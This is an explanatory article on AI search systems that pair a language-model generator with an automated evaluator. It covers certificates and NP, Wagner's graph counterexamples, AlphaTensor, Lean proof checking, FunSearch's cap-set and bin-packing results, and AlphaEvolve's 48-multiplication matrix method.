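# Search with automated evaluators: how AI systems produce new mathematics and algorithms, and what checking their outputs offers

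## What is a search with an automated evaluator?

A search with an automated evaluator solves problems by having one part of a computer system propose answers and another part test them. The part that proposes answers is the generator, which in recent systems is usually a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code. The part that tests them is the evaluator, which automatically scores each candidate or else accepts or rejects it. The two run in a generate-and-check loop, in which results on earlier candidates shape later ones, either because the generator receives the best candidates so far as input or because training on them changes the generator. The loop ends with an artifact, a finished object that contains the result, such as a program, a mathematical object like a graph, or a proof.

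Google DeepMind built FunSearch, AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve on this pattern. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to many mathematical problems, also calls the two parts the generator and the evaluator. The pattern is older than language models. It is useful because, for many problems, testing an answer takes far less work than finding one.

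### Solving and checking

One can factor 8,051 by hand by dividing it by the primes in order, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first 22 divisions leave a remainder. The 23rd, by 83, gives exactly 97. Someone who is given 83 and 97 can confirm the factorization with a single multiplication. The pair is a certificate, meaning data that lets anyone confirm a claim with much less work than it took to find the data.

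The gap between the work of factoring a number and the work of checking its factors widens quickly as the numbers grow. In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to help factor a 270-digit challenge number called RSA-896. This took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 30 years, according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. Weis (2026) gives the two 135-digit factors in *RSA-896*, and a laptop can multiply them in an instant, so readers can check the result without trusting Weis, Claude or the software. Ordinary computers still can't feasibly factor 2048-bit numbers of the same kind, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, but checking a proposed factorization of one would still take only a single multiplication.

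Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, makes the idea exact. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, defines the class NP by means of a checking relation $R(w, y)$, where $w$ is an instance of a problem and $y$ is a proposed certificate. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if three things hold:

- the answer for $w$ is yes exactly when some $y$ satisfies $R(w, y)$;
- that $y$ is not too long, at most a fixed power of the length of $w$;
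- a computer can test $R$ in polynomial time, in a number of steps that also grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

For the question "is this number composite?", $y$ is a divisor and the test is a division.

Every NP problem therefore has, by definition, certificates that can be checked in polynomial time. It is a conjecture that some of these problems take longer than that to solve. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, and if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find the certificates for any NP problem. Most complexity theorists believe that the classes differ. One of Cook's reasons is that programmers and engineers with strong commercial motives have spent decades looking for fast algorithms for the hardest NP problems and have found none. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-produced proof that VP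 ≠ VNP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains as the counterpart of P ≠ NP for computations built from addition and multiplication. P ≠ NP itself remains unproved, though theorists have regarded the VP ≠ VNP result as a "warmup" for it since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

A computer can decide in polynomial time whether a number is composite, so it can show that factors exist without finding them. No known method for ordinary computers finds the factors in polynomial time, and Cook thinks factoring is unlikely to be among the hardest problems in NP. The belief that factoring is hard is separate from the belief that P ≠ NP, and both are unproved.

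Checking an answer is not always easier than finding one. Problems in NP have short certificates for yes answers, but theorists doubt that short certificates for no answers exist in general. Some tasks are easy to solve and hard to check, as *The Metacomplexity Structure of Search Problems* (2026) points out, because a solver needs only one good answer for each input, while a checker has to be right about every answer that anyone might submit. For example, it is trivial to write a program that halts, but Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

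### What a search costs

Given a fast checker, there is always a crude way to solve the problem: propose candidates one after another and test each. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) draws the consequence that the gap between checking and generating lies wholly in the cost of search. A simple formula shows how much depends on the generator. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

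$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A generator that is right once in a thousand attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 99 percent chance in 5,000. A generator that is right once in a million attempts needs about three million attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If the probability of success on each attempt is zero, more attempts do not help.

These odds are useful only because the evaluator can identify a correct candidate. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) compares the formula with majority voting, in which a system takes the most frequent answer. Voting stops improving as the number of answers grows, because a plausible wrong answer can be more common than the right one. A system with an evaluator needs only one correct candidate, even among thousands of wrong ones.

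Blind repetition does not change $p$. A generate-and-check loop is meant to raise it, and how well that works depends on what the evaluator returns.

A binary evaluator returns yes or no. A graded evaluator returns a number that says how good a candidate is. Cook gives a small formula with four variables, P, Q, R and S, each of which can be true or false, and four clauses:

- P or Q or R
- not P, or Q, or not R
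- P, or not Q, or S
- not P, or not R, or not S

The task is to make all four clauses true. Setting every variable to true satisfies the first three and fails the last. A binary evaluator returns "no", as it would for a much worse candidate. A graded evaluator that counts satisfied clauses returns three out of four. Switching R to false then raises the count to four, which solves the problem. A computer could try all 16 settings of four variables, but it could not try every setting of 300. With a graded score, the search can keep a change that raises the count from 950 clauses to 951 and build on such small improvements.

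A search that climbs by small changes can get stuck at a candidate that every small change makes worse, although a much better one exists further off. Even so, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), which introduced FunSearch, lists a rich score among the conditions under which the method works best. The paper excludes theorem proving from the method's scope because it was unclear how to score a proof that is only partly right. Liu (2026) similarly observes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that searches for mathematical examples do best when the objective is a computable number.

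### Where the candidates come from

Evolutionary search is one way to use scores to find better candidates. It keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of the better ones, scores the copies and discards the worse. Improvements accumulate in the population, so the generator need not change. A population of near-identical candidates stops improving, so many versions maintain several separate populations. When the candidates are computer programs, the method is called genetic programming, which long predates language models. For each kind of problem, its practitioners had to design by hand the operations that alter a program, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe as difficult work that requires knowledge of the problem.

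A language model can take over that job. It generates text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution it learned in training, so the same request yields different programs on different runs. Because it was trained on a great deal of human code, it tends to make changes that a programmer might make, whereas older methods made random ones. It can also generate nonsense that looks correct, so the evaluator has to check its output. Romera-Paredes and colleagues doubt that the model uses much context about the problem and call it a source of diverse programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". Their model was frozen, meaning that its weights, the numbers set during training, did not change during the search.

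Reinforcement learning does change the weights. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes it as training in which an agent interacts with an environment to learn which sequences of actions bring the most reward. The reward can be just an evaluator's score. *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks* (Wagner, 2021) showed how much this simple setup could achieve in graph theory, the study of networks of points (vertices) joined by edges.

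One of his examples concerns a conjecture about every connected graph with $n \ge 3$ vertices:

$$\lambda_1+\mu \ge \sqrt{n-1}+1.$$

Here $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which vertices are joined, and $\mu$ is the largest number of edges that can be chosen so that no two share a vertex. Wagner set $n = 19$, so building a graph took 171 yes-or-no decisions, one for each possible edge. A small neural network made these decisions in order. A program computed $\lambda_1+\mu$ for each finished graph, the algorithm kept the graphs with the lowest values, and training adjusted the network's weights to make the choices in those graphs more likely. The network had no information about the conjecture or how the program calculated the score. After 5,000 rounds, which took a few hours on an ordinary PC, the search found a graph with a value of 5.16, below the conjectured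 minimum of 5.24. Anyone could check that graph with a short calculation.

Wagner later learned that another mathematician had already disproved this conjecture with a graph of 600 vertices, but Wagner also refuted several conjectures that were still open. For one of those, the network never found a counterexample, but its best graph with 30 vertices was a long path with a star near the middle, and Wagner enlarged that shape into a counterexample with 203 vertices. It is less clear how much the neural network contributed. *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023) reports that two Monte Carlo methods, which search by random sampling, refuted the first conjecture within seconds, so a good score and a quick search were enough for that problem.

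AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system from 2022, searched a far larger space. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual entries. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for methods with fewer multiplications into a single-player game. The game starts with a tensor, a three-dimensional table of numbers, that represents matrix multiplication. Each move subtracts a simple tensor and corresponds to one multiplication in the final algorithm. If the table reaches all zeros, the subtracted tensors add up exactly to the starting one, which guarantees that the algorithm is correct. The player loses one point per move, so shorter algorithms score higher. A game that ends before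 the table reaches all zeros loses further points based on an estimate of how many moves were still needed, which makes the outcome graded rather than yes-or-no.

The search found a method with 47 multiplications that works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found better methods for other sizes, such as one that multiplies a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix with 76 multiplications instead of 80. Fawzi and colleagues also used the fact that checking is easier than solving to make training data. Breaking a tensor into few simple pieces is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, but adding pieces together is easy. So they generated random pieces, summed them, and trained the network to recover the pieces from the sum.

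### Proofs and the Lean kernel

A graph or a list of multiplications can be checked directly. For a general theorem, the search has to produce a proof, and a computer can check the proof only if it is written in a language that makes every step explicit. Programs that did not learn from data were already finding proofs of this kind in the 1990s. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether a short set of equations was enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The logician Alfred Tarski and his students worked on the question but did not settle it. On 10 October 1996 EQP, a program developed at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof that it was, after searching for about eight days.

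McCune (1996), the mathematician in charge, wrote in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* that "proofs found by programs are always questionable." His remedy was to have a theorem prover write out its proof in full detail and have a second program, simple enough for people to read line by line, check it. The prover EQP could not yet write out such a record, so McCune used its proof to guide another prover, Otter, to a proof of the same theorem, which the simple program then checked. In *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras*, Grabowski (2001) formalized the result in Mizar, a proof assistant, which is software that lets people write statements and proofs as code that a computer can check.

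Lean is the proof assistant that most AI systems for mathematics now use. It is also a programming language, and definitions, theorems and proofs are all written as Lean code. A user usually builds a proof with tactics, commands that transform the current goal into simpler goals until none is left. Tactics can be elaborate, and a language model can write them, but nobody has to trust them because they produce a fully explicit proof, which a small program called the kernel then checks. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026) illustrates this check with the claim that 3 is odd, where "odd" means equal to $2k + 1$ for some whole number $k$. A proof that uses $k = 2$ fails because that gives 5, but one that uses $k = 1$ passes. Lean has several independent kernels, so checking a proof with more than one can reveal a flaw in a kernel. Its shared library, Mathlib, holds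 more than 270,000 theorems that new proofs can use.

Lean's kernel is a strict binary evaluator. If it accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in use. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that whether the statement matches what its author meant is a separate question that needs its own review.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with Claude. The proof was written in Lean code, about 17 million lines according to Liu, and came with a short explanatory note that specialists could not follow. "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization," one of them wrote to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI. Much AI safety research instead tries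 to find out what a model knows, including latent knowledge, which the model uses but does not reliably report. Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, does not use any of this information. If anyone can check an output, how much does it matter what the model believes?

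## How did FunSearch find larger cap sets?

FunSearch is a useful first case because its language model was given very little information about the problem. The model only rewrote one short function, about a million times, while an evaluator ran each version and measured the result. The best-known results concern cap sets.

A cap set is a collection of vectors in which no three distinct vectors sum to zero modulo 3. Each vector is a list of $n$ entries that are 0, 1 or 2, and modulo 3 means that only the remainder after division by 3 counts, so 1 + 2 = 0. Three distinct vectors sum to zero exactly when their entries in each position are all equal or all different. Players of the card game Set look for such triples. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features with three possible values, so a card can be written as a vector with $n = 4$, and a cap set is a collection of cards that contains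 no such triple. The largest has 20 cards.

Mathematicians know the largest possible size of a cap set only up to $n = 6$, where it is 112. For $n = 8$ there are 6,561 vectors, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the size of the search space at around $3^{1600}$. But checking a proposed cap set is quick. For any two vectors, exactly one other vector brings the sum to zero. A set of 512 vectors has 130,816 pairs, and for each pair a program only has to look up whether that other vector is in the set.

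### A greedy program with one missing part

FunSearch searches for a program that generates the vectors rather than for the vectors themselves. A person writes most of that program, the skeleton, and leaves one function for the language model to change. For cap sets, the skeleton is a greedy algorithm. It gives every vector a numerical priority, then goes through them from highest to lowest priority, adding each one to the set unless it would complete a zero-sum triple with two vectors already there. The language model changes only the function that computes the priority.

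The search starts from a function that returns 0 for every vector, so all vectors tie and the program considers them in dictionary order. For $n = 2$, it takes 00 and 01 but skips 02, since those three sum to zero. It then adds 10 and 11, after which every remaining vector would complete such a triple. The result has four vectors, the most possible.

The same thing happens in every dimension. No three distinct vectors made of 0s and 1s sum to zero, so the program never skips one of them. It skips every vector that contains a 2, because replacing the 2s with 0s gives one vector it has already added, replacing them with 1s gives another, and the three sum to zero. The program therefore returns exactly the $2^n$ vectors without a 2.

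In three dimensions, that gives 8 vectors, one fewer than the maximum. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, describes a set of nine: all vectors $(a, b, a^2+b^2)$, with the last entry taken modulo 3. A priority function that returned 1 for those nine and 0 for the rest would make the same greedy program select them. In eight dimensions, the starting function gives 256 vectors, whereas FunSearch found a set of 512. The previous record was 496, according to Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, a critical review by a computer scientist at New York University.

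### How the loop works

Each round began with a prompt that contained two earlier priority functions, sorted by score and renamed `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`. They were followed by the first line of a new function, `priority_v2`, which the model completed. Two examples worked better than one, and further examples added little. The frozen model, Codey, which Google built for writing code, wrote four versions of the new function for each prompt.

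An evaluator then puts each new function into the skeleton and runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, once for each dimension of interest. The score is the size of the resulting cap set. According to the supplement by Romera-Paredes and colleagues, each cap set program was limited to 30 seconds and two gigabytes of memory. The evaluator discards programs that crash, exceed these limits or return something invalid. It also discards any new function that calls an earlier version included in its prompt.

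The remaining programs go into a database with ten islands, separate populations that all start from the same trivial function and evolve independently. Every four hours, FunSearch wipes the five islands whose best programs score lowest. It restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island, which gives stuck populations a better starting point.

Within an island, FunSearch groups programs into clusters by their signature, the list of their scores on all inputs. Two programs that give the same sizes in every dimension share a cluster, however different their code is. To build a prompt, FunSearch picks an island at random and then picks clusters on it with probability

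$$P_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}},\qquad T=T_0\left(1-\frac{m \bmod N}{N}\right).$$

Here $s_i$ is the overall score of cluster $i$, for example the mean of the scores in its signature, and $m$ is the number of programs the island has stored so far. The rule has the form of the Boltzmann distribution in physics, with $T$ as the temperature. A lower temperature makes high-scoring clusters more likely to be chosen. The temperature falls steadily from $T_0 = 0.1$ toward zero and jumps back up after every $N = 30{,}000$ programs.

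Even at a temperature of 0.1, FunSearch is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to pick a cluster that scores one vector higher. Much of the population's variety therefore has to come from the islands.

FunSearch draws one program from each chosen cluster, and shorter programs are more likely to be drawn. Because all programs in a cluster have the same scores, this keeps the code in the prompts short without lowering its performance.

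The database, the model and the evaluators ran at the same time. A typical experiment used 15 samplers (the processes that query the model) and 150 evaluators on ordinary processors. One of the harder searches generated about two million programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that repeating it with StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400.

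### The 512 vectors

Only 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions. At that rate, a team that stopped after 20 runs would more likely than not have missed it.

The winning function is short and compares entries in mirrored positions: the second with the last, the third with the second to last, and the fourth with the third to last. The researchers also looked at the vectors in the order the program added them. The first 128 were exactly the zero-free vectors in which at least two of the three mirrored pairs match. The next 256 had four nonzero entries each, and the last 128 had five. With further rules for these two groups, the researchers described the whole set directly, without a greedy search. This description resembles the construction of the Hill cap, the optimal set of 112 vectors in six dimensions.

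### Capacity, and a symmetry in the code

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest size grows as $n$ increases than about any single dimension. If $c_n$ is the largest size in $n$ dimensions, the capacity is

$$C=\sup_n c_n^{1/n},$$

so that $c_n$ grows roughly like $C^n$. Joining every vector of one cap set to every vector of another gives a cap set in the combined dimension. A single cap set with $s$ vectors in $n$ dimensions can therefore be multiplied with itself indefinitely, which proves that $C \ge s^{1/n}$. By this measure the 512 vectors were no record. They give $512^{1/8} \approx 2.181$, while the 112 vectors in six dimensions already gave 2.1955.

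Better bounds come from admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into enormous ones. These also consist of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2, but under different rules:

- every vector has exactly $w$ nonzero entries;
- no two vectors have their nonzero entries in the same positions;
- for any three distinct vectors, there is a position where the entries are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in some order.

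An admissible set has full size if it contains one vector for every choice of $w$ positions out of $n$. Fred Tyrrell's *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022) used this approach to raise the bound on $C$ from 2.2174 to 2.2180, the first improvement in nearly two decades. The new bound comes from a cap set in 56,232 dimensions.

FunSearch evolved a priority function for admissible sets in the same way and found a full-size one for $n = 12$ and $w = 7$, which raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the function. It loops over positions 0 to 11 and, except when looking up entries, uses each position's number only to compute its remainder after division by 4. Positions 0, 4 and 8 therefore form a group, as do 1, 5 and 9, and so on.

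To make the pattern clearer, the researchers evolved the function further, adding a tiny penalty for each high-priority vector that the greedy program had to skip. The new function was longer, but its regularities were easier to see. Rotating the entries within any of the four groups left a vector's priority unchanged. This didn't guarantee that the set had the same symmetry, because the greedy program skips some vectors, but the researchers checked the set separately and found that it did.

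Fewer than 1 percent of full-size admissible sets for $n = 12$ and $w = 7$ have this symmetry. Yet three of five runs found a full-size set, and all three sets were symmetric in this way. The researchers then rewrote the skeleton to build only symmetric sets. This made the search space far smaller and let them go to higher dimensions. They found a full-size set of 3,003 vectors for $n = 15$ and $w = 10$, then a partial set of 237,984 vectors for $n = 24$ and $w = 17$. The partial set shows that the cap set capacity is at least 2.2202.

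Romera-Paredes and colleagues also tried a conventional constraint solver on the full-size sets. They ran 1,024 copies in parallel for at least 50 hours each. With constraints Tyrrell had designed by hand, the solver succeeded for $n = 11$ but not for $n = 12$.

Davis considers this exchange between program and reader the most interesting part of the project, and gives 99.99 percent of the credit for it to Jordan Ellenberg, the cap set specialist among the authors. He notes that the exchange depended on readable code, since a neural network that found the same sets opaquely would have given Ellenberg nothing to read.

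*X-evolve* (Zhai and colleagues, 2025), another search with a language model, has since raised the record to 2.2203, using an admissible set of 1,270,863 vectors for $n = 27$ and $w = 19$. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (Hametner and Tyrrell, 2026) proves that no single cap set, multiplied with itself, can give the best possible bound. The proof uses any given cap set to construct a larger one in a higher dimension with a strictly better growth rate. Applied to the 2.2203 record, this construction would improve it only in the 452nd decimal place.

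Larger gains came from new constructions. Lu lists a bound of 2.22175 that Naslund announced, and in November 2026 proved that the capacity exceeds 2.2292. That increase over Naslund's bound is more than three times FunSearch's whole improvement, from 2.2180 to 2.2202. Lu's proof combines older work on set families with a new recursive construction, and one of its building blocks comes from FunSearch's 512 vectors with a coordinate deleted. Lu needed only the published vectors, not the model that helped find them. The best upper bound is still about 2.755, so nobody knows whether the true value is close to these records.

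### What did the language model contribute?

Davis argues that the model's role was shallow. The prompt omits the greedy program and the evaluator, and he writes that the model is "never told what problem it is working on". He adds that even an AI with superhuman mathematical ability would have no chance to use it in this setup. This slightly overstates the point, because the starting function that Romera-Paredes and colleagues published has a one-line description that mentions adding a vector "to the cap set". A prompt built from that function therefore includes the problem's name, but it contains nothing else about cap sets, and the scores affect it only through the order of the two examples.

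The researchers tested how much each part of the system mattered by running each variant five times on the symmetric admissible set problem for $n = 15$ and $w = 10$. The complete system found the full 3,003 vectors in two runs. With one example per prompt instead of two, it found them in one run. The variants without islands, without the skeleton, and without evolution (where the model always received the starting prompt) never found them. With only five runs per variant, even the difference between two successes and none could be due to chance. The average size of the sets found is more informative, and it dropped most when the researchers removed the skeleton or evolution.

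Swapping the model for StarCoder changed less. None of its five runs found the full set, but it still beat the 2022 bound on capacity. The researchers also replaced the language model with random edits to the code, drawn from a list of operations they had tuned using FunSearch's best programs as a guide. This generated more than 50 million programs but stalled at least 240 vectors short of the full set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that it still did better than they had expected, which they take as a sign of how much the skeleton and the evolution contribute.

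The language model's main advantage over the random edits was that it was much faster. Davis obtained figures for FunSearch's best run from one of the authors. The run began 1,161 vectors short of the full set, was 468 short after 840 calls to the model, 75 short after 88,548 calls, and complete after 1,732,100. The random edits needed more than a million programs to come within 800 vectors of the full set. Since the prompts held so little mathematics, the model's speed most likely came from its familiarity with human code.

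Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that FunSearch also succeeded because it favours short programs. Listing the largest admissible set takes more than 200,000 vectors, while the function that generates it has only a few lines. If good solutions have a regular structure, searching for short programs is a sensible way to find them. The researchers relate this loosely to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

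Davis calls the comparison with Kolmogorov complexity a red herring. A program of about 40 lines could compute the exact size of the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility, but it would be hopelessly slow. His objection holds for Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time. It is weaker against the underlying idea, because the evaluator's time limit removes slow programs before their length is considered. Davis also sees little evidence that the language model tends to write concise code. The selection rule favours short programs regardless, but none of the published tests removed that rule, so its effect on the results is unknown.

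### Packing bins

The same method works on problems where the answer is a procedure. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must be placed in a bin before the next appears, using as few bins as possible overall. Two simple, widely used rules are first fit, which puts the item in the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which puts it in the bin with the least remaining space that can still hold it. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores each bin, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score.

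Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the evolved functions on four standard collections, OR1 to OR4, and on lists of items with sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling problems. The table shows the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum that usually cannot be reached without seeing all the items in advance.

| Test set | Items per list | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
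|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OR1 | 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 250 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 500 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull | 5,000 | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull | 10,000 | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull | 100,000 | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The advantage did not depend on a lucky run, since all ten runs on the Weibull lists beat both standard rules.

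The best function for the OR collections gains by accepting a tight fit when almost nothing is left over and otherwise keeping the remaining space large enough to use. Bins there hold 150 units and items measure 20 to 100. If an item of size 50 arrives when one bin has 69 units free and another has 110, best fit puts it in the first bin and leaves a gap of 19, which no later item can fill. The evolved function scores that bin 0.98 and the roomier bin 0.99, so it puts the item in the second. A bin with only 52 units free would score 4 and get the item instead.

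A packing score in this table establishes less than the size of a cap set, because it is an average over particular lists. The 512 vectors are a cap set, and no further test can change that. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that the evolved rule generalizes, because they evolved it on lists of 120 items and its lead over best fit grew on longer ones. But the longer lists had the same bin size and drew their items from the same range. FunSearch evolved a different function for the Weibull lists, and the test lists again followed the same distribution as the training lists. The function for the OR collections contains fixed thresholds, such as 2, 3 and 21 units of free space, and there is no reason to expect them to suit other bins or items.

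Mathematicians who later used FunSearch have run into this limit. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), on a problem about permutations, reports that programs evolved on a fixed set of instances tend not to generalize well to others. The experiments cost about $10 in total, and occasionally using larger models brought no visible improvement.

### Where the method applies

Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that FunSearch works best when a problem has the rich score already mentioned and an efficient evaluator, and when someone can write a skeleton with one isolated part to evolve. Cap sets, admissible sets and bin packing meet all three conditions, as do two further problems in the supplement. In one, from the theory of noisy communication channels, FunSearch found a set of 754 elements, where the previous best had 748. In the other, which involves finding large sets that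 avoid a pattern called a corner, it improved two lower bounds.

Davis suspects that "works best" should read "works at all". He adds that the skeleton must be able to produce a good solution when given the right function, which is harder to verify in advance. A greedy algorithm that fixes all priorities at the start might be wrong for the problem, and evolving the function would then not help. He also asks how many other problems the team tried without success, which the published results don't show. Overall, he thought FunSearch looked like one of the "most niche and least promising" ways to apply AI to mathematics. That forecast now looks mistaken, since DeepMind's AlphaEvolve extended the same loop to many more mathematical problems.

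FunSearch did not extend to theorem proving, which lacked a score showing how close an attempt was to a complete proof. A proof checker rejects a proof with one gap, whether the gap is easy to fill or contains the entire difficulty.

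## How does AlphaEvolve improve programs, and what has it found?

FunSearch rewrote one short function in a human-written program. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, can rewrite most of the program, including its search method. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues applied it to matrix multiplication, more than 50 other mathematical problems, and Google's own data centres and chips (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

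A user supplies a working program and an evaluator. Comments in the program mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest stays fixed, like FunSearch's skeleton. The starting code can be as simple as functions that return constants. The evaluator runs the program and returns one or more numbers, which AlphaEvolve tries to increase.

At each step, AlphaEvolve takes one program to improve and several others as inspiration from a database. The prompt includes these programs, their scores, and any background the user adds, such as equations or whole research papers. FunSearch's prompts had no such background. The prompt's instructions can also evolve. The language model generates possible wording for them, which is stored in a second database.

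The model usually answers with diffs, each pairing a passage of the existing code with its replacement, so it can change distant parts of a long file without writing out the rest. When the code is short, it can rewrite the whole block.

AlphaEvolve tests each new program on small, easy problems first, and only programs that do well go on to harder ones, so rejecting a broken program takes little computing time. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as simplicity. Novikov and colleagues found that optimizing several scores often helped even when they cared about only one of them. They suggest that programs that do well on different scores tend to have different structures, which gives the model more varied examples to work from.

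The database preserves variety by keeping separate islands of programs, as FunSearch did, and by borrowing from MAP-Elites, a method that sorts candidates by type and keeps the best of each. An unusual program can then survive even if a more common type scores higher.

FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python, drew millions of samples from a small model and gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve evolves up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, needs only thousands of samples, and does better with stronger models. The first version combined Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced many candidates quickly, with the slower and more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro. Because AlphaEvolve needs fewer samples, it can use slower evaluators, spending around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. Testing a million candidates for even one hour each would take 114 years of computing.

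Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time. On matrix multiplication, results got worse when they removed evolution, left background out of the prompt, stopped evolving the prompts, allowed changes to only one function, or used only a small model. On a sphere-packing problem, they tested the first two changes, and both made results worse. They ran each setting three times.

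### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. Strassen's algorithm for 2 × 2 matrices shows how such methods work. The schoolbook method takes eight multiplications and Strassen's takes seven, each of which multiplies a combination of entries of $A$ by a combination of entries of $B$. Two of the seven are

$$\rho_1=a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}),\qquad \rho_2=(a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}.$$

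In their sum, the two $a_{11}b_{22}$ terms cancel, leaving $a_{11}b_{12}+a_{12}b_{22}$, the top right entry of the matrix product. The other entries are also sums and differences of the seven products, most of which are used in more than one entry.

Any method of this kind with $r$ multiplications has the form

$$AB=\sum_{s=1}^{r}L_s(A)\,R_s(B)\,P_s,$$

where $L_s(A)$ and $R_s(B)$ are the two combinations and the matrix $P_s$ records where their product goes. Each term corresponds to a rank-one tensor, a table in which every number is a product of three coefficients, one each from $L_s$, $R_s$ and $P_s$. As in AlphaTensor's game, the method is correct if these tables add up to the one for matrix multiplication.

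For 4 × 4 matrices, $A$, $B$ and their product have 16 entries each, so the table has $16^3=4{,}096$ numbers. Sixty-four of them are 1 and the rest are 0. To check a method with 48 multiplications, a computer adds up 48 small products for each of the 4,096 positions and checks that each total exactly matches the number in the table. A laptop can compute these fewer than 200,000 products in a fraction of a second.

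The entries of $A$ and $B$ can themselves be matrices, so one can split a large matrix into blocks and use the same method again to multiply the blocks. Applying Strassen's method twice in this way multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Mathematicians already had methods with fewer than 49, but those do not work on blocks. AlphaTensor found a method with 47 that does work on blocks, but only in arithmetic modulo 2. AlphaEvolve found one with 48 that works on blocks and for complex numbers. Applying it five times multiplies 1,024 × 1,024 matrices with $48^5$, or about 255 million, multiplications, compared with $49^5$, or about 282 million, for Strassen's method.

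AlphaEvolve found the 48 terms indirectly, by altering a program that searches for them. Novikov and colleagues gave it a standard program that starts from random coefficients and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error in the table. The evaluator ran each altered program from several random starts and scored it on the lowest number of terms it reached and how often it reached that number. Coefficients that are nearly right do not make a correct algorithm, so the evaluator rounded each one to the nearest integer or half-integer before testing the sum.

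AlphaEvolve reached the better program through 15 successive edits. Among other things, the new program added random noise to help the search move away from poor solutions, and gradually increased a penalty on coefficients far from an integer or half-integer. AlphaEvolve improved the best known count of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. For instance, the count for multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix fell from 66 to 63. It only matched the best known counts for two 3 × 3 matrices (23) and two 5 × 5 matrices (93).

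The 48-multiplication method used complex numbers even when the matrices held only real ones. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed them with a change of coordinates. For any invertible matrices $U$, $V$ and $W$,

$$\operatorname{Trace}(ABC)=\operatorname{Trace}\big((U^{-1}AV)(V^{-1}BW)(W^{-1}CU)\big),$$

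where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Because this identity encodes matrix multiplication, each choice of $U$, $V$ and $W$ turns one correct method into another with the same number of terms. They found a choice that makes every coefficient a rational number, and the new method works in every number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0. They also note that another researcher had announced a similar 48-multiplication result before AlphaEvolve's.

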